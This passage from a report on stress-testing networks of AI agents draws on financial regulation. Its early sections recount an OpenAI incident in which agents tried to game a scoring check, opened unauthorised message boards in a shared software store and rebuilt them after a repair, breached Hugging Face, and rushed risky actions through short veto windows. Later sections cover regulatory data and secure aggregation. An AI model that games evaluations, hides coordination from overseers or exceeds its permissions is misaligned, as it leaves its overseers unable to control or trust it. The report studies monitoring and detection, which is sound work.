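The messages also show a large group of agents acting on a false belief. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, the agents concluded that the scoring system would inspect their records and fail them if they had cheated, but OpenAI had no such check. Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the correct answers, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they could have achieved a perfect score by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent much of the next few days looking for ways around the supposed check.

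Other false claims did not last as long. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset without warning, and one early theory was that a shortage of memory caused this. The theory lost support after agents reported resets that happened when they had plenty of memory left. Another agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets from very little evidence, and others soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong.

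The belief about scoring probably survived because it was hard to test. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not tell the others what had happened. Another wrong forecast of resets led some agents to rush their plans, because they had to act before they could find out whether it was true.

These few cases, all from one incident, suggest that an agent's chance of noticing an error may depend on whether it can check a claim before acting on it. The arithmetic for chains and hubs gives every agent the same chance. A tester could plant two equally plausible false statements, one easy to check and one hard, and compare how far they spread.

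The agents invented some safeguards, with mixed results. They used "hold" and "veto" messages to stop one another from interfering with shared work. One agent sensibly took over another agent's job when that agent did not respond, after first waiting for others to object. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, which went ahead when nobody replied in time.

One agent also accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, although at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

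### What OpenAI knew about the links

A stress test based on the planned network would have treated the agents as separate. In a matrix like the one used for loans between banks, every entry would have been zero, and so would the feedback gain. Yet people at OpenAI had already seen signs that the plan was wrong, as OpenAI's own timeline shows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the software store |
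| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | Staff responding to a security alert find agents using the store as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store unavailable |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a rebuilt store, which removes the old messages |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
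| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July and did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. This resembles the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had recorded many of the problems before the run. A new test would have had limited use unless its results reached someone with the authority to stop the agents.

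Replacing the store broke the existing links, but agents still tended to form them. OpenAI had trained the internal model while agents could use the earlier boards. It later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication had stayed about as common, while the more serious kind had risen sharply. After the repair, agents found a different way to leave messages in the same store.

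### Tests that could find unplanned links

In the simplest test, which needs no AI, a tester would leave a harmless marker in every service that one agent can use and then check whether a second agent can see it. This would probably have revealed that agents could communicate through the software store, because the store did not separate its users. But the tester would have to think of every way to leave a marker, and Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating through several features of the store and through outside services.

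A cautious tester could instead assume that any two agents with access to the same service can communicate, unless someone has shown that they can't. This would overstate the number of links, but it would show how much damage could follow if all of them were real. Stress testers in finance assume a severe shock for the same reason.

A tester could also look for the effects of a link between agents without knowing how the link works. The tester would run the same agents on the same tasks twice, once with shared services and once with a separate copy of every service for each agent. If the agents behaved more alike when they shared services, or did things that none could do alone, they would probably be affecting one another.

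Such a test would need enough agents and a reason for them to seek help. Suppose one agent in 500 would start a message board under the conditions of the test. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 50 agents and 86% with 1,000. If every task were easy, even 1,000 agents might have no reason to start one. The test should therefore include impossible tasks and give some agents a long time to work on them.

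Links can form after a test ends, so someone also has to watch the agents while they work. OpenAI has expanded its use of automatic monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident in detail, and the next group of agents may communicate differently. OpenAI also plans to define in advance which kinds of unauthorised coordination its staff must report to senior people.

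The July incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would behave like this. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it never intended to release the main model. In later experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI provides with its products.

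In one respect, though, the links in July should have been unusually easy to find. OpenAI owned all the agents, ran the store that connected them and had records of what they wrote. If the agents had belonged to several companies, even the simple marker test would have required the companies' cooperation.

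## What data a stress test needs, and who holds it

Regulators hold much of the data needed for a financial stress test because laws passed after 2008 require firms to report it. For AI agents, the data is held by the companies that own the agents, the suppliers of their models and the operators of the services the agents use. Outside finance, few of these companies have to share this data with a regulator before something goes wrong.

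### What financial authorities can see

Banks have long sent supervisors regular reports on their assets, debts and capital. But when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, these reports could not show who stood to lose from its hundreds of thousands of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Lehman had agreed most of these contracts privately with individual firms.

Governments responded by requiring firms to report their trades to databases called trade repositories. This took years:

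| Trades | Decision to collect the data | Start of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives in the EU | 2009, by G20 leaders | 2014 |
| Swaps on individual shares in the US | 2010, by Congress | 2021 |
| Repo and securities lending in the EU | 2015, by EU lawmakers | 2020 |

In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos failed after using swaps to build up huge positions in a few shares, and its banks lost over $10 billion. Each bank knew about its own contracts with Archegos but not about the other banks' contracts. Reporting of such swaps in the United States began only that November.

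In the EU, both sides of a derivatives trade report it, so regulators can compare the two reports. In the early years, the reports often did not match. Regulators also have to recognise a company when reports spell its name differently. In 2012 the G20 endorsed a system of legal entity identifiers, which gives each company its own 20-character code.

These records now help to set up system-wide stress tests. The Bank of England used data on derivatives, repo and securities trades to find the most important firms in sterling bond markets and then to scale up participating firms' answers in its exercise, according to Banque de France and the Bank of England. The two central banks also say that national data cover each institution's balance sheet well but leave out too much of the financial system. International data cover more of it but describe each institution less accurately. They add that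 the models still miss groups that combine, say, a bank and an insurer.

Data are also lacking on deals that two firms make directly with each other. Until December 2024, the US had no regular data on a part of its repo market, worth about $2 trillion, where firms trade without a clearing house. Private markets are so opaque that filling data gaps is an official aim of the Bank of England's current exercise. Where data on links are missing, modellers have to estimate the links from totals.

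Authorities make one-off requests for data that no regular report contains. In the French exercise, for example, authorities asked firms what they expected their counterparties to do. Even when the data exist, a different regulator may hold them, and authorities often need a formal agreement to share them.

### What a test of AI agents would need

The table below is inferred from the tests and experiments described so far. Its last column simplifies EU and UK law.

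| Data | Who holds them | When they go out of date | Who could demand them in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and their owners | Companies that deploy the agents | Within days, or minutes for temporary agents | Supervisors, from regulated firms |
| Model and version | Deploying company and model supplier | At each update | Supervisors, from regulated firms |
| Tools and permissions | Deploying company | At each change of settings | Supervisors, from regulated firms |
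| Who calls whom, and how often | Companies on both sides, and operators of shared services | Within hours | Supervisors, but often from only one side |
| Shared suppliers | Deploying company; suppliers know their own subcontractors | Within months | Supervisors, from regulated firms and some large suppliers |
| Automatic limits and stop rules | Deploying company, exchanges and other services | When someone changes or overrides a limit | Supervisors, from regulated firms and exchanges |
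| Incident records | Deploying company, model supplier and victims | Slowly, though the agent may have changed since | Supervisors; the European Commission, for the most capable models |
| Access to run the agents in new conditions | Deploying company and model supplier together | At each update, or when the supplier retires the model | Supervisors, from regulated firms; the European Commission, for the model alone |

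Even counting a company's agents is difficult. If an agent starts 50 temporary helpers to finish a job, the company could count one agent or 51. A stress test mainly requires information about what the agents can do together, so the company could report the purpose of each group of agents and the most money the group can move. The report would not change every time a helper started or stopped.

If companies give 5% of their agents, chosen at random, a new model, instruction or permission each week, a complete inventory would describe only about half of the agents correctly after three months and 7% after a year. At that rate, a stress test using data as old as that in the French exercise, which tested portfolios more than a year old, would be almost useless. Companies also need to record the exact version of each model, because some suppliers let customers use a general name that automatically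 switches to the newest version. The switch could change the behaviour of all a company's agents without any action by the company.

Links between agents are the hardest data to collect, because no company sees all of them. Suppose a bank's agent gets prices from supplier A and has supplier B as a backup, and both suppliers' agents take their prices from the same data service. The bank knows its suppliers, and each supplier knows its own data source, but someone has to combine their records to discover that a failure at the data service would affect both suppliers. Besides a list of approved connections, the tester would need logs of the calls agents actually made, because agents can form new connections while they run.

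Past records cannot show how agents would behave in a crisis that has never happened, so a tester also has to run the agents. The company that deploys an agent has its instructions and tools, but the supplier usually controls the model, so a realistic test needs help from both. If the supplier retires the version of the model that was tested, nobody can repeat the test.

### What existing records leave out

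The most thorough survey of what regulators know is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of the authorities collected data on firms' use of AI, usually through surveys. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none more often.

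A test for herding most needs data on whether AI makes firms trade alike, but few authorities tracked this. Many collected reports of cyber incidents, but it was often hard to tell which ones involved AI. Firms also classified models inconsistently, so a firm that adapted an outside supplier's model might report it as the supplier's or as its own. If ten banks adapted the same model and six called it their own, a survey would show only four depending on the supplier.

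More frequent data exist but are less detailed. The US Census Bureau publishes a survey every two weeks that asks companies whether they use AI to produce goods or services. According to the Financial Stability Board, the survey's coverage of the largest financial institutions is uneven. The answers also do not distinguish an agent that trades from one that summarises emails.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed good practices for financial firms, including monitoring their own adoption of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The proposals are not binding. Firms that follow them will have better records, but regulators will still have to ask for those records.

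#### Trading algorithms

Since 2018, EU rules have required firms to identify the algorithm responsible for a trade when they report it to regulators, using codes that each firm makes up itself. These reports are probably the closest thing to a register of trading agents, because they link each algorithm to its trades. Regulators can also ask a firm for its algorithms' limits and risk controls.

An algorithm's identification code does not show which foundation model it uses, or whether it uses one at all. Two banks could run almost identical agents under unrelated codes. If firms reported the model and version behind each code, regulators could use the trade data they already collect to check whether agents with the same model sold at the same time.

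#### Suppliers in the EU and the UK

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services and to say which ones support important functions. The register is useful for finding suppliers that many firms share. However, it describes contracts, and a test of agents requires data on what the agents do. If a bank uses a foundation model through a cloud company, its contract is with the cloud company, so the register may list the model's developer only as a subcontractor or not at all.

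European authorities have also named 19 critical technology suppliers and put them under direct supervision, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The suppliers include cloud companies, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group.

The UK started later. Four cloud companies came under its critical third parties regime on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added five more companies, as Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported:

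| Date of first oversight or designation | Companies |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

Regulators can set rules for these companies, gather information from them and investigate them, according to HM Treasury (2024). In July they gained these powers over the big cloud companies, as Parliament's Treasury Committee had wanted. The nine companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google and Microsoft sell access to foundation models, so the regime may cover some models through their cloud services. Breeden told the committee that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

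The regime covers only the resilience of particular services to UK financial firms. This limit matters for BlackRock, which sells an investment management platform called Aladdin to other institutions. A resilience test would show whether such a platform keeps working. In Kohli's simulation, though, the worst selling came from risk rules that worked as intended for many clients at the same time, so a supplier could pass every reliability test even if its customers all sold on the same signal.

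#### The AI Act and public lists of agents

The EU's AI Act covers AI in general. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for suppliers of general-purpose models by demanding documents and evaluating the models. Suppliers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

The model is only one part of an agent, so the Commission could find out how a model behaves without learning which banks use it, what instructions they give it or which accounts it can reach. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so if a thousand agents sell the same shares while working normally, there may be no incident to report. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but that category does not list trading, though it includes credit scoring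 for individuals.

Public lists of agents and tools are meant to help software find other software. The Agent2Agent protocol, for instance, lets a company publish a "card" with an agent's address and skills. A registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, lists tools that developers can use. Neither shows who uses an agent or a tool, or how often. A bank also has no reason to list an agent it uses only internally.

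Authenticating agents in customers' accounts, as Barr wants, could fill part of this gap. If every agent had to identify itself, a bank could count them and see how much money they could move. The bank still would not know what the agents would do in a run, or how many of them could also access accounts at other banks.

### Adding up trades without seeing them

Regulators can measure some things without collecting the underlying data. In secure aggregation, companies disguise their figures so that others can calculate only the total. Kohli proposes using it to measure how closely AI advisers on different wealth platforms trade together.

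Suppose that on one day the advisers on platform A sell £40 million of shares, those on B sell £30 million and those on C buy £10 million. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

| £ million | Real net purchases | Secret numbers | Figure sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | +17 and +52 | 29 |
| B | −30 | −17 and +8 | −39 |
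| C | +10 | −52 and −8 | −50 |
| Total | −60 | 0 | −60 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the regulator gets the right total without seeing any platform's trades. Real systems choose the numbers from a huge range, so nobody can infer a real figure from the disguised one. But platform A can subtract its own sales from the total and learn that B and C together sold £20 million. The method therefore works better with many platforms.

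A series of totals can also reveal information about individuals. If a regulator publishes the total for 1,000 clients one day and for 999 of them the next, a large change might expose the missing client's trades. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that the published figure would be almost as likely with or without any one client. In Kohli's strictest setting, one client's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.65, apart from a tiny allowance. This noise is large enough to hide one client's data, but it may not hide the data of a whole platform.

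#### What the total can show

Suppose four platforms each buy or sell £10 million of shares a day. In one market, A always trades in the same direction as B, and C in the same direction as D. In the other market, the pairs are A with C and B with D:

| Day | First market (A, B, C, D) | Second market (A, B, C, D) | Total in both (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sell, sell, sell, sell | sell, sell, sell, sell | −40 |
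| 2 | sell, sell, buy, buy | sell, buy, sell, buy | 0 |
| 3 | buy, buy, sell, sell | buy, sell, buy, sell | 0 |
| 4 | buy, buy, buy, buy | buy, buy, buy, buy | +40 |

Kohli estimates the equivalent number of independent traders by squaring the number of traders and dividing by the average squared total. With four traders, and each £10 million trade counted as 1, the totals in both markets are −4, 0, 0 and 4, and their average square is 8. Each market therefore has the equivalent of 16/8, or two, independent traders. If all four always traded in the same direction, the result would be one.

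The regulator can therefore see that the platforms are trading together but not which ones are connected. It also can't tell from the total whether A copied B or both reacted to the same news. The regulator could ask for the total of A and B alone, but secure aggregation hides less when the group is smaller. More elaborate cryptography makes it possible to run a whole cascade model on disguised data, but each company must first know its own links.

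#### How accurate is it?

Protecting clients' privacy reduces accuracy very little when there are many clients, because the noise needed to hide one client stays the same size while the total of synchronised trades grows with the number of clients. In Kohli's simulation, the noise in the strictest privacy setting changed the estimate by 0.2% with 100,000 clients and by 0.002% with 10 million.

A larger error comes from having too few days of data. Even without any noise, Kohli's formula gives a typical error of 4% for 1,260 trading days (about five years) and about 32% for 20 days. A regulator could use the method to measure how closely advisers usually trade together, but the method would be slow to show a sudden increase during a crisis.

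Daily totals can trigger a trading cap much sooner than that. Kohli's cap on the advisers' trading reduced tail selling by 41% in one set of runs when it used exact totals. It did just as well with noisy totals from 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it reduced tail selling by only 24%, and false alarms triggered the cap on an extra 23 days in every 100.

The method also depends on platforms reporting accurate figures. Because the figures are disguised, the regulator can't notice if a platform makes a mistake or lies. Auditors could check a sample of platforms' records, though this would give up a little secrecy. Each platform must also know which of its trades came from AI agents, which requires part of the inventory the system was designed to avoid.

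### Who should be able to see the data?

Companies have good reasons for keeping some of this information secret. If rivals learned that a fund's agents sell after a 3% loss, they could push the price down by 3% to profit from the forced sales. An agent's instructions may contain a firm's whole investment strategy. In the UK and French exercises, authorities promised not to use firms' answers against them, and companies would probably want the same promise here.

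Attackers could also use a central map of agents to find the agent with the widest permissions or the supplier whose failure would do the most damage. Hiding the names of popular suppliers would not help much, since many are already public. Permissions and stop rules are more sensitive, and a regulator that kept them all in one place would create a new common exposure, because a single breach could reveal them all.

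The Financial Stability Board reports that collecting data takes a lot of work for both firms and authorities. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it credited to simple questions that firms with little to report could answer easily. Detailed reporting could start with the few firms whose agents can move large sums without approval, while a small broker that uses an agent to take notes could answer one question a year.

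These arguments together are strong against copying everything into a permanent central database, but weaker against requiring companies to keep records in a common format and produce them on request. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, relied on logs that OpenAI had kept. If companies delete such logs after a few days, investigators can't obtain them later, even with the legal power to demand them.

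Leaving all the records with companies also has a drawback, because a regulator cannot request them and wait for replies during a crisis that lasts minutes. It would need to know in advance at least which firms use which models, how much their agents can move, and whom to call to stop them.

### A minimum for three kinds of test

A regulator does not need all the data on the list to begin. The following minimum is an inference, not an official proposal:

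| Test | Question | Minimum data | Who keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault | How much depends on one model or supplier? | Owners, purposes, model versions, main suppliers, maximum amounts and stop rules | Regulator, with updates every quarter and after major changes |
| Cascade | Would a fault spread? | The same, plus call counts, spare capacity, retry limits, measured reactions and incident records | Companies, in a common format; the tester gets what it needs for each test |
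| Live exercise | How would agents react to one another in new conditions? | The same, plus access to run the agents with simulated accounts and tools | Companies; the coordinator sees only what the agents do |

The common-fault test only requires adding up the limits of agents that use the same model. Suppose the agents of 20 brokers can sell up to £2 billion of shares a day in total, and 14 of the brokers, which account for £1.5 billion of that limit, use the same model. A fault in the model could lead those agents to sell at most £1.5 billion a day. Actual sales could be lower, because many of the agents might do nothing. But if the market can absorb only £500 million a day, the regulator knows which model to examine first. It is also useful for the regulator to learn that a broker cannot say how much its agents could sell.

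For the cascade test, hourly counts of calls between companies could be enough to study an overload. To study false information, the tester would also need to know how often agents accept a false statement, because call counts don't distinguish misleading messages from harmless ones. Companies could measure this rate themselves and report it as a percentage. Some links would still be missing from the data, so the tester should add likely ones and see whether the result changes.

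Companies could keep their agents private in a live exercise, but they would have to record the exact version of everything they ran, or nobody could tell later whether the results still applied. Financial supervisors could require banks to take part, but might have to persuade model suppliers and firms outside their authority. The Bank of England already relies on informal meetings to learn how such firms use AI, according to Breeden. In other industries, it is often unclear which regulator could order several companies to test their agents together, so the first exercises there would probably depend on volunteers.
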